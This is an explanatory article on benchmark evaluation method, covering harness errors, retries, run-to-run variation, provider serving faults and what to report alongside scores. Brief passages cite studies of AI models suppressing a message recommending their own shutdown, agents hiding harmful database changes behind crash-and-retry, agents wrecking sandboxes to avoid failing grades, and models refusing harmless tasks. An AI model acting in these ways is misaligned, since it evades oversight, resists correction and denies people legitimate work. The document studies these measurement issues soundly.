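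| Correct replies to the four prompts | Ordinary accuracy | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 5, 6, 6, 6 | 95.8% | 33.3% |
| 5, 5, 6, 6 | 91.7% | 11.1% |
| 4, 6, 6, 6 | 91.7% | 6.7% |
| 3, 6, 6, 6 | 87.5% | 0% |

One lost reply in an otherwise perfect family cuts that family's score by two-thirds. This lowers family pass^4 over the whole benchmark by 0.49 points, 16 times the 0.03-point drop in ordinary accuracy. If all five harness errors had affected one model, each in a different perfect family, its score would have dropped by almost 2.5 points, slightly more than the gap between third and fourth place. A harness that lost 1% of replies at random would reduce a perfect model's expected score to 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%.

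The effect on the score also depends on whether the losses cluster. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, which lowered its score by 4.4 points, from 67.4% to 63.0%. Its refusals fell in only six families. The same number scattered at random would have lowered the score by about 15 points.

Kelly and colleagues count every failure as zero, including refusals, because they think a model should not refuse harmless, basic tasks. This is a good rule for a test of reliability, since someone who needs an answer every time is no better off with a refusal than with a mistake. The rule is harder to justify for harness errors, which do not come from the model, but there were only five of them, so the choice made little difference.

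To check how much the rule mattered, they recalculated the scores with every refusal, cut-off reply and harness error counted as correct, which gives an upper bound on each model's score. Claude Fable 5.2 rose from 73.7% to 76.9% and passed GPT-6.1 Terra. In all, three pairs of neighbouring models changed places, and the other 12 models kept their ranks.

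## Telling a pipeline fault from a change in the model

Suppose a model scored 80% on a benchmark of 1,000 items in March, and its successor scored 74% in October with the same harness. Both scores are out of all 1,000 items, so the harness marked 60 fewer answers correct for the successor. The successor may be a worse model, the harness may have lost or misread some of its replies, or the two runs may differ partly by chance.

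### How much scores vary by chance

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measures how far a score moves when nothing has changed. The study combined three open models with two coding agent programs and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, with a standard deviation between 0.7 and 1.8 points.

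The variation remained even at temperature zero, where a model should always pick its most probable token. This is partly because rounding on the servers depends on the hardware and on how the servers group requests. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The two runs looked in different places, and only the second solved the task. Changing the temperature can also change the average score. With one agent program, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, so an evaluator who switched to zero between two runs to reduce noise could cause an 11-point drop.

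Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs of each version an evaluator needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% significance level. These figures use their median standard deviation of 1.5 points.

| Real difference | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 5 points | 2 |
| 10 points | 1 |

If each run has the same standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain a six-point drop, but it could easily have contributed 2 points. Results on a single task can vary far more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model's score on one task ranged from 0 to 0.679 between runs that started from the same state.

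### Missing items

The easiest check is to compare the IDs of the items sent with those of the replies received. In the invented example, the March run is complete, but 15 requests failed in October and the harness counted them as wrong. The evaluator then sorts every item by outcome and version.

| Outcome | March, old version | October, new version |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 740 |
| Wrong | 190 | 205 |
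| Unreadable reply | 10 | 40 |
| Failed request | 0 | 15 |

The 60 missing right answers correspond to 15 more wrong answers, 30 more unreadable replies and 15 failed requests. If the harness parsed the wrong answers correctly, the extra unreadable replies and the failed requests account for at most 45 of the 60, and fewer if the model would have got some of those items wrong anyway.

In real data, such a table can show that two similar drops have different causes. Scores on both IFBench and a set of olympiad mathematics problems fell by about 4 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Format failures account for almost all of the IFBench drop, but Xu and Wu's counts for the mathematics problems look quite different.

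| Outcome, of 5,000 replies | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 2,648 | 2,445 |
| Wrong | 2,326 | 2,555 |
| Format failure | 26 | 0 |

Sol had no format failures in mathematics and gave 229 more wrong answers, so a more tolerant extractor would not have removed the drop.

Failed requests need a closer look because they may not be a random sample. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models opportunities to act against people's wishes, such as by suppressing a message that recommends shutting the AI down, and collected over 600,000 samples. About 6% of samples failed, and another 1% failed at first but succeeded on an automatic retry.

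They reasoned that the failures could affect their conclusions only by removing one kind of behaviour more often than another. This could happen if a particular action crashed the test environment, or if long replies led to larger requests that failed more often. Failures at random moments would also be more likely to affect longer conversations, which would bias the result if conversation length were related to how the model behaved.

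Järviniemi and colleagues therefore scanned the error messages. More than 95% of the errors came from outside the test environment, for example from fetching the key that gives access to a model. A manual check suggested that the errors came in bursts: every new run failed for a short time, and then none did. Both findings suggest that most failures happened before the model had written anything, so its behaviour could not have caused them.

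This is good evidence, but up to 5% of the errors, or about 0.3% of all samples, are not explained this way. An effect that small could matter only where the behaviour is very rare, as it was for some combinations of model and scenario.

In the invented run, the evaluator can apply the same test to the 15 failed requests. If they all failed within two minutes, before any text came back, the new version's answers probably did not cause the failures. If they failed after several minutes of generation, the lost items may be the ones that were hardest for the model.

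### Reading failures and successes

The evaluator next reads all 40 replies that the extractor could not parse. Suppose the new version has started putting its answers in bold, which the extractor cannot handle, and 30 of the 40 answers are correct.

A random sample of the other replies can reveal faults that the outcome table misses. The sample should include replies marked right, since the harness may have misread some of those too. If the evaluator reads 50 replies from either group and finds no misreadings, the true rate in that group is probably below 3/50, or 6%. That would mean at most about 12 misreadings among the 205 wrong answers and 44 among the 740 right ones. Because 44 is not much less than the whole drop, finding no misreadings in 50 right answers is only weak reassurance.

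Reading doubtful cases finds errors more efficiently than reading a random sample. Berriche and colleagues used a language model to grade replies in their cybersecurity audit. They checked a random sample of 80 of its verdicts and found no errors. They then checked 120 cases where the grader had found no answer or its result differed from a regular expression's, and found seven errors. An evaluator can run two extractors over the stored replies and read those where the results differ.

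Results from many models can also show which items to read. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for questions that strong models tended to get wrong and weaker ones right, along with related patterns. Such a question may have a wrong reference answer or a grading fault. Experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the flagged questions, depending on the benchmark. The method assumes that a benchmark measures one underlying ability, so it can also flag a sound question that requires an unusual skill.

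### Re-scoring and re-generation

The evaluator now writes an extractor that reads bold type and applies it to the stored replies from both runs. The old version's total rises from 800 to 806 and the new version's from 740 to 770, so the gap shrinks from 60 items to 36. If both totals had risen by 30, the gap would have stayed at 60, and the original extractor's fault would not explain the drop.

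Re-scoring isolates the effect of the extractor because the replies stay the same. Re-generation isolates a single cause less cleanly, because the model's randomness and any change at the provider can affect the new replies as well as the setting under test. Berriche and colleagues analysed five of the 15 failure modes in the cybersecurity audit by re-scoring and four by re-generation. They used comparisons between models, inspections of the data or other methods for the rest.

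One of the four involves CyberMetric, whose paper specifies random sampling at temperature 1.0, although the released script in effect always takes the most probable token. When the auditors followed the paper instead of the script, Primus-Merged's score rose from 17.2% to 57.2%, and 274 of the 500 verdicts changed. The net gain was 200 right answers, so 237 answers became right and 37 became wrong. The auditors did not measure how much replies vary between identical runs, so some of these verdicts might have changed without the new setting. A difference of 40 points is far too large to be mostly chance, but not knowing this variation would be a serious problem if the difference were 2 points.

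The audit's main result on rankings also required new model outputs. Berriche and colleagues ran all ten models again, standardising prompts, settings and scoring as far as the benchmarks allowed. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one of the eight benchmarks. The tenth, GPT-5.4, never moved more than one place.

The largest changes were on MMLU-CS, a set of 100 computer-security questions, where all four models specialised in security fell three to seven places and Gemma-4 rose six. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was −0.47 on MMLU-CS, 0.03 on SecEval and between 0.42 and 0.73 on the other six benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

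When the auditors resampled the questions 5,000 times, every shift of three or more places in the rankings kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples, so the choice of questions does not explain the shifts. But resampling questions does not test for variation between replies, and several settings changed at once, so it is unclear which one moved a model. GPT-5.4 also graded the replies, including its own. Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded the other nine models' replies on nearly all the tasks and agreed with 99.6% of the verdicts, so favouritism by the grader is unlikely to explain the shifts.

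### Running the old version again

Re-scoring cannot detect a change in the harness or at the provider that altered the replies. The evaluator checks for such a change by running the old version again in October as a control, with the same code, settings and provider as the new version.

If the control also scored about 74%, the drop would have little to do with the new version. If it scored about 80%, the cause would have to be specific to the new version, but it could still be a pipeline fault, such as the trouble with bold type. In the example, the control gets 797 items right with the new extractor, nine fewer than in March. That difference is within ordinary variation and gives no sign that conditions have changed.

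The control is still a better baseline than the March run because both October runs used the same set-up. It is best to alternate requests between the two versions, so that an hour of trouble at the provider affects both. Berriche and colleagues point out that a hosted model can change while keeping its name. A provider may also have withdrawn the old version. In either case, an open model with fixed weights can serve as a control for the harness, though not for the provider's servers.

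### Splitting the six points

The last comparison uses only the items that both versions answered. The control got 12 of the 15 lost items right, about the same rate as on the rest of the benchmark, so the lost items do not seem unusually hard. Without them, the control got 785 of 985 items right and the new version got 770.

| Comparison | Old version | New version | Gap | Share of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
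| Original scores | 800 | 740 | 60 | |
| Both re-scored with one extractor | 806 | 770 | 36 | 2.4 points from unreadable replies |
| Control in place of the March run | 797 | 770 | 27 | 0.9 points from chance or changed conditions |
| Only items both versions answered | 785 | 770 | 15 | 1.2 points from failed requests |
| Left over | | | | 1.5 points |

The figure for failed requests is based on the assumption that the new version would have done about as well as the control on the lost items. The bounds from the previous section do not depend on this assumption, and they put the remaining gap between 12 and 27 items.

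The remaining 1.5 points could be a real decline or chance. Suppose the control alone answered 65 of the 985 shared items correctly and the new version alone answered 50 correctly. If the versions were equally good, the difference between the counts would have a standard deviation of about √(65 + 50), or 11. The observed difference of 15 is not much larger. An approximate 95% interval for the real change on such questions runs from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 3.7, so the evidence is against a loss of six points but compatible with a loss of three.

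More runs would narrow this interval. If scores varied as much as they did for Bjarnason and colleagues' agents, an evaluator would need about 16 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting a 1.5-point difference.

### When the answers really have changed

Even when faults explain most of a drop, the rest may come from a change in the model rather than from undiscovered faults. In their study of GPT versions, Xu and Wu found a change that lost items could not have caused. They retried every failed request until it succeeded, and none of the 135,000 replies was missing or cut off.

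They called an item reliably changed if its success rate over 50 replies moved by at least 20 percentage points between versions and a statistical test ruled out chance. To check the method, they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, and at least 95% of the shuffles produced no reliable changes. The table shows the changes from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Benchmark | Change in score | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
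|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every comparison between model versions showed both gains and losses, even when the score rose. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the mathematics score rose by 7.3 points, yet 6% of the problems became reliably harder. A higher total can therefore hide a real loss on the items a particular user cares about. A mix of gains and losses is also a clue to the cause, because a fault that only destroys replies cannot turn wrong answers into right ones.

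The fall in mathematics is well established for the 100 problems tested. With 5,000 replies from each version, the standard error of the difference is at most 1 point. It is much less certain that Sol is worse at olympiad mathematics in general, since 15 problems became reliably harder for it and nine easier. Twenty-four tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 31% of the time.

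A single reply per item does not reliably show which items have changed. When Xu and Wu drew one reply per item from each version, 396 verdicts differed across all their comparisons, but only 207 of these matched a reliable change in the same direction. Of the 457 reliable changes, 232 produced no difference in verdict. In the invented run, the 65 items that only the control got right are therefore worth reading for signs of a fault, but the new version may still be able to answer some of them correctly.

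The study has one weakness in separating pipeline faults from model changes, because it tested the models one after another. It collected all of GPT-5.4's replies first, then GPT-5.5's and then Sol's, over two weeks in the summer of 2026. A fault in OpenAI's servers during the last phase would therefore look like a decline in Sol. Nothing in the study suggests that this happened, but having a complete set of replies does not rule it out.

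### Faults in serving the model

A provider's servers can make a model's answers worse without any change to its weights. Users also get the worse answers, and re-scoring the stored replies will not fix them because the replies themselves are bad. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such faults that overlapped in August and September 2025.

The first fault began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change to how the servers shared their load. The second began on 25 August, when a faulty configuration started to produce occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English replies and obvious syntax errors in code. The third fault, in a compiler, sometimes made the software drop the most probable next token. Whether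 this happened depended on unrelated conditions, including whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting. The company says that it "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations" and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The size of the first fault helps explain this. With 0.8% of requests misdirected, a score of 80% would have fallen by only 0.6 points, even if every misdirected request had produced a wrong answer. At 16%, the score could have fallen by as much as 13 points, but only in a run during that hour.

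Running the old version as a control may not expose a fault of this kind. The character fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for three days and Sonnet 4 for about nine, so a control run on an unaffected model would have looked normal while the fault was affecting the model under test. Running the new version again a few days later, or through another company's platform, is more useful. Neither the character fault nor the compiler fault affected third-party platforms, and misdirected requests on Amazon's platform peaked at 0.18%.

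The evaluator should also compare the dates of a run with the provider's incident records. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), opened on 27 October, listed batch jobs among the affected services while OpenAI was still investigating whether there was a problem. A record with no incident is weaker evidence, because providers may take weeks to recognise a fault. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) announced the full explanation of the three faults on 17 September, six weeks after the first one began.

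The software developer Willison remarks in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded, and cites the 2025 incident as an exception. A second exception came in the spring of 2026, when Claude Code users complained for weeks and Anthropic's tests did not at first reproduce the problems. One cause was a bug that made Claude lose its earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A benchmark made of fresh sessions would never trigger it. Another cause was an instruction to keep final replies to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. The instruction passed several weeks of testing, and Anthropic found a 3% drop only when it removed lines of the instructions one at a time and used a wider set of evaluations.

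Users' records provided evidence that the benchmarks had missed. Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had begun editing code sooner, after less research (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her claims, but the symptoms it describes closely match those she found. A benchmark run through the unaffected developer interface would have shown no decline, so an evaluator investigating such complaints has to test the product the users were using.

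## Re-running missing items without biasing the score

If the 15 failed requests in the October run never reached the model, the evaluator can send them again. If the new version gets 11 of them right, its total rises from 770 to 781 out of 1,000, and the upper and lower bounds coincide because no item is missing. The model has still had only one attempt at each question. Re-running an item that the model has already failed, however, gives it a second attempt.

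### Which items to re-run

In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 54 agent benchmarks. They re-ran a trial only if the infrastructure or the configuration had caused the error.

| Re-run | Do not re-run |
|---|---|
| Provider outage, burst of rate-limit errors or failed login | Agent runs out of time |
| Sandbox that fails to start | Model refuses the task |
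| Grader that crashes because an outside resource is missing | Agent's approach exceeds the output or context limit |
| Corrupted result file or failed upload | Grader correctly finds the task unsolved |

When the cause was unclear, they read the record of the trial and noted their decision.

*InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computer infrastructure, decides whether to re-run a failed attempt by when the failure happened. If the environment fails before the agent starts, the harness tries again without recording a score. Once the agent has started, the attempt counts, even if the agent cuts off its own network connection. Otherwise an agent could avoid a failing grade by wrecking its sandbox. The rule is easy to apply, but it seems to penalise an agent for a provider outage halfway through a task, whereas Shi and colleagues would re-run the attempt.

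If only the grading failed, the evaluator can grade the stored work. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found this problem on a public leaderboard for airline customer service. The grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and one general-purpose agent often finished in a way that did not trigger it. Only 51% of the agent's conversations received a grade, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. Liu graded those from the published logs, with no new model calls, and the agent's accuracy on 41 tasks rose from 30% to 43%. This closed a 13-point gap with an agent built for the benchmark.

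Replies that hit a length limit are harder to repair fairly. If the evaluator raises the limit and re-runs only the unfinished replies, the model gets a second attempt only on the items where its first ran too long. The new attempt may be short and correct by luck. Re-running every item under the new limit avoids this advantage.

### The effect of retries

Suppose each attempt at an item passes with probability *p*, ends in an error with probability *e*, and otherwise gives a wrong answer. The harness tries again only after an error, up to *r* times. The item passes on the first attempt with probability *p*, on the second with probability *ep* (an error, then a pass), on the third with probability *e*²*p*, and so on. Adding these gives:

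pass rate = *p* + *ep* + *e*²*p* + … + *e*ʳ*p* = *p*(1 − *e*ʳ⁺¹)/(1 − *e*)

With *p* = 0.6, *e* = 0.2 and *r* = 3, the pass rate is 0.6 × 0.9984/0.8, or 74.9%. It is 60% without retries and 72% with one retry. No number of retries can raise it above *p*/(1 − *e*) = 75%, the pass rate among attempts that end without an error.

Whether the model deserves those 15 points depends on what would have happened in the attempts that ended in errors. Let *q* be the 75% and let *s* be the share of those attempts that would have passed if nothing had gone wrong. The true pass rate is then *p* + *es*. With enough retries, the measured rate exceeds it by:

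*q* − (*p* + *es*) = *e*(*q* − *s*)

If the network drops requests at random, *s* equals *q* and the retries correct the score without biasing it. If only attempts that were already failing end in errors, *s* is zero, the true rate is 60%, and all 15 points are bias. If half of the lost attempts would have passed, the score is 5 points too high.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent and that every item has the same *p* and *e*. During an outage, a retry seconds later will probably fail too. If a fifth of the items always cause an error, retries leave the score at 60%. Differences between items can also reduce the gain. Suppose half of the items pass 90% of the time and never cause errors, while the other half pass 30% of the time and cause errors 40% of the time. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.2, but three retries raise the score to only 69.4%. That is close to the true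 score, which is 70% if the errors are random. Leaving the errored items out of the total would give 75%, because most of the remaining items would be easy.

Retrying wrong answers as well as missing ones would change what the test measures. A model that passes 60% of the time would pass at least once in four attempts 97.4% of the time.

### Malformed replies

Some harnesses treat an unreadable reply as an error and retry the request. This helps some models much more than others. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), which tests how well models produce random samples, discards invalid outputs, including refusals, and retries up to five times. On one group of tasks, Llama-3.2-1B needed a retry on 68.6% of calls and GPT-5.4 on none. Weak models did not always need the most retries. On text and code, the highest rates were 13.6% for Mercury-2 and 10.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

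*UnpredictaBench* argues that retries do not bias its measures because they describe only the valid samples. On an accuracy test, the same policy would keep malformed answers from counting against a model. Readers can at least see which models benefited from retries in the paper's table of retry rates.

Retries may do little for a model that keeps making the same mistake. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026), malformed output caused 30% of task failures for a small Llama model and under 1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most of Llama's retries would probably have produced the same malformed output, because the models ran at temperature zero, where repeated runs added almost no new information. A retry policy would therefore probably have favoured Llama less than one would expect from those percentages.

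There is also some evidence that errors are correlated with poor performance. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game, the models that needed the most retries tended to make more illegal moves and lose more often. This compares different models rather than attempts by one model, so it is only weak evidence that *s* is lower than *q*.

### Retries that leave no trace

An evaluator may not know that the harness is retrying. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, studied how often agents damage a company database and found that the underlying harness re-ran a whole task up to five times after any error. It loaded a fresh database each time and kept only the last attempt, so an agent could make a harmful change, crash, and start again without the change being counted.

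Khurdi limited the harness to one attempt per task but let it try each request to the model up to three times. If all three tries failed, the whole run counted as an error, so no run could disappear. However, the harness did not record the individual retries.

Khurdi also handled runs that ended in errors without re-running them. On one task, DeepSeek V3.2 passed ten of 16 runs and the other six ended in errors. The paper reports damage in none of the 16 runs, with an upper bound of six.

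### How Inspect handles errors

The evaluation framework Inspect can retry at three levels.

| Level | What starts again | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Request | One call to the model | Unlimited retries |
| Sample | The whole item | No retries |
| Task | Samples without a completed result | Up to 10 retries in an eval set, a group of evaluations run together |

Unlimited request retries can hide an outage. The *Eval Set Config Reference* from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, warns that a run can keep showing "Running" while the provider refuses every request. Sample retries and task retries also multiply, so with three sample retries and the default ten task retries, an item could get up to 44 attempts.

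UK AISI's *Handling Errors* explains how an evaluator can set a threshold for errors. With a threshold of 0.1, a run fails if more than 10% of its samples have errors. On GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, a run with 19 errors would be logged as a success, even though the bounds on its score would be almost 10 points apart.

With sample retries on, Inspect restarts a sample that errors and stores the earlier errors with the final result. UK AISI warns that this can shift the results, because if a bug in the agent affects only certain inputs, those inputs get more attempts and so more chances to succeed. UK AISI recommends checking afterwards that retried samples do not score very differently from the rest.

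That check can show that errors fell on unusual items, but not whether the retries were fair. A retried item's result shows how the model does when no error occurs, which is *q*. *s* is still unknown, and the transcripts of the failed attempts hold the evidence for it. Reading a few dozen would show whether the model was close to an answer or had already gone wrong.

Inspect does not treat refusals as errors by default, so it scores them. An evaluator who chooses to treat them as errors should make sure that Inspect does not keep re-running them until the model complies. Inspect also has a setting that scores errored samples. It applies only after any sample retries run out, and an eval set still re-runs those samples if it retries the task, so a new result can replace a failure the evaluator meant to count.

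After a failed run, the evaluator can retry from the log. Inspect keeps the completed samples, runs the others, and writes a new log beside the old one. It takes the model endpoint and other settings from the old log, but the evaluator can change some of them, such as the number of connections. Inspect also executes code specified in the log, so UK AISI advises retrying only logs from a trusted source.

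To reuse a completed sample, Inspect has to match it to the right item. UK AISI's *Eval Sets* explains that automatic numbering fails if the order of the dataset changes. If Inspect detects its own shuffle command, it does not reuse samples, but it does not detect other ways of shuffling. Giving every item its own identifier solves the problem.

If the whole process crashes, the evaluator must recover the log before retrying. Inspect keeps a separate database, for three days, of results it had not yet written to the log. Recovery adds these results to the log and marks the samples that were in progress as cancelled, so that a retry will run them. If an agent hangs on the same items every time, recovery and retry can repeat forever. The evaluator can instead record the samples in progress as final errors. If every expected sample is then final, Inspect marks the log as a success.

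This option is dangerous during an outage. Suppose a provider stops responding when 100 GPQA-Diamond questions have finished and the other 98 are in progress. If the evaluator kills the process and declares those 98 final, the run is marked successful with nearly half of the benchmark missing. A second setting caps how many samples the evaluator can declare final. With a cap of 0.1, Inspect would refuse to finalize the 98 because they are more than a tenth of the 198 questions. In an automatic recovery, it would re-run them instead. The evaluator has to set the cap and should avoid 1.0, which means one sample, not 100%.

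### The fill-in policy of a proofs benchmark

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 models on 15 kinds of task, such as writing and checking logical proofs, and graded the results with a program. They matched batch results to problems by identifier, not by position.

Their re-run policy varied from model to model. They re-ran malformed outputs and failed calls, "typically at least three times and sometimes more". If a problem still produced no response, for example because of a server error, they removed it from that model's total. They counted incomplete or malformed replies as answers.

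The re-runs favour models that often produce malformed output. Suppose one model always writes a readable proof and is right 45% of the time, while another is right 30% of the time, wrong 30% and unreadable 40%. After three re-runs, the formula gives the second model 48.7%, which puts it ahead of the first.

Some of that gain may be fair, since the benchmark tests reasoning and not formatting. But Arkoudas and Batzoglou report that the trouble came especially from reasoning models, which often ran out of output tokens on difficult tasks. Grok 4 was the worst case. An attempt that runs out of tokens on a hard proof is less likely than average to have succeeded with more, so *s* is probably well below *q*. The hardest problems may also have failed on every re-run, which would have limited the gain.

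Removing problems with no response could also raise some models' scores. Advanced GPT models often declined to answer the hardest problems. If any of those cases counted as "no response", the models' totals left out problems they would probably have failed.

The policy may have disadvantaged the Claude models. Arkoudas and Batzoglou ran them mostly in provider batch jobs and filled in missing results with individual requests, which had smaller allowances.

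| Model | Batch: output limit | Batch: reasoning | Fill-in: output limit | Fill-in: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64,000 | 32,000 | 21,333 | 12,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64,000 | 16,000 | 21,333 | 12,000 |

A proof that did not fit in the batch job had even less room in the re-run. Sending the missing items in another small batch with the same settings would have been better.

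Arkoudas and Batzoglou say they did not use pass@k, which gives credit if any of several attempts succeeds. This is true for readable proofs, which got no second attempt if they were wrong, but malformed proofs were re-run, sometimes several times. They disclose this policy and flag malformed outputs in the published files. A count of re-runs for each model would let readers judge how much the policy mattered.

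### Practical traps

A re-run may not call the model at all, because many harnesses cache replies to save money. The evaluation tool Promptfoo keeps them for 14 days by default, and lmms-eval's *Response Cache* calls the model only for new or changed requests. If the cache has stored a failure as a normal reply, the re-run will return the same failure. Promptfoo does not cache empty replies, but a check for empty text would have missed SecEval's error messages. If a re-run finishes in seconds and uses no tokens, the evaluator should clear the cache and try again.

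The model behind an endpoint may have changed since the first run. Arkoudas and Batzoglou collected results for some models over almost a year, and queried Grok 3 under a name ending in "latest", which a provider can point at a new version. Shi and colleagues publish the dates of their runs for this reason. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) fixed the host for one model that several hosts could serve, and re-ran any run that another host had partly served.

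An evaluator can test whether anything changed between runs by re-running some items that worked the first time. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are missing, and the evaluator re-runs them two months later with 100 random others as a control. If about 12 of the control's verdicts would flip by chance, the test can detect only changes of about 7 points or more. This is crude, but the missing items are a tenth of the benchmark, so a 7-point change in their score would move the total by only 0.7 points.

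Re-running only a favoured model is a more serious problem. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the better of two runs is on average 0.8 points above the true score, and the best of three is 1.3 points above it. An honest evaluator can also inflate the score by looking for faults only after a disappointing result, because even if those faults are real, nobody has looked for the ones that helped the model or hurt its rivals.

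*Trust and Task Completion* has a mild version of this problem. An audit of 1,910 exchanges with a simulated user found that 11% of its decisions were wrong. The study excluded a run only if a mistake could have caused a failure in that run. Runs that passed because of a mistake stayed in, so the exclusions could only raise the pass rate.

Evaluators can avoid this bias by writing the re-run rule before they see the scores and applying it to every model. In *Async-RBench* (2026), each planned run contributes one valid score, and a re-run can replace an attempt only if that attempt could not be scored, never because it scored low. *OptiArena* (2026), which tests whether models can improve algorithms, has a similar rule for exclusions. If an infrastructure fault forces it to drop a game, it drops that game for every model in the comparison.

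A re-run can leave no record of the original failures. Inspect's eval sets delete the logs of failed runs after a retry succeeds, unless the evaluator turns this off. A LangChain guide suggests not logging errored runs and then re-running the missing examples into the same experiment, so the finished experiment shows no sign of the errors.

Keeping old logs also protects against mistakes in new code. When Liu re-graded four files from a telecoms benchmark, a newer grader misidentified the type of agent, and the files' scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The command still printed a score for each file, so an evaluator who had overwritten the old results could have mistaken the drop for a real finding.

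### What to publish beside the score

In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) examined 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating models. None reported, alongside the main score, how many runs had failed, crashed or been skipped. Of the 51 scoring procedures they classified, 31 dropped failures without a visible count and 11 absorbed them into the score. They propose publishing the full record of each run, the rule that produced the score, and a list of everything the rule left out. Liu asks for the share of attempts that were graded and the grader's version.

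A short table would cover most of this for the October run. The dates and retry counts are invented, like the rest of the example.

| What to report | October run, new version |
|---|---|
| Final score | 781 of 1,000 (78.1%) |
| Score before the re-run | 770 of 1,000 (77.0%), failed requests counted as wrong |
| Items re-run, and why | 15, rejected before the model wrote anything |
| Extra attempts | 18 in total, at most two per item |
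| Items still missing | None |
| Dates | First run 6 October, re-run 8 October |
| Model and settings | Same dated version, provider and limits both times |
| Extractor | Version that reads bold type, applied to both models |
| Logs | Both runs, including the 15 original errors |

The re-run raised the score by 1.1 points. If another model had scored 77.5%, readers could see from the scores before and after the re-run that the ranking of the two models depended on those 15 items, and could check the errors themselves.
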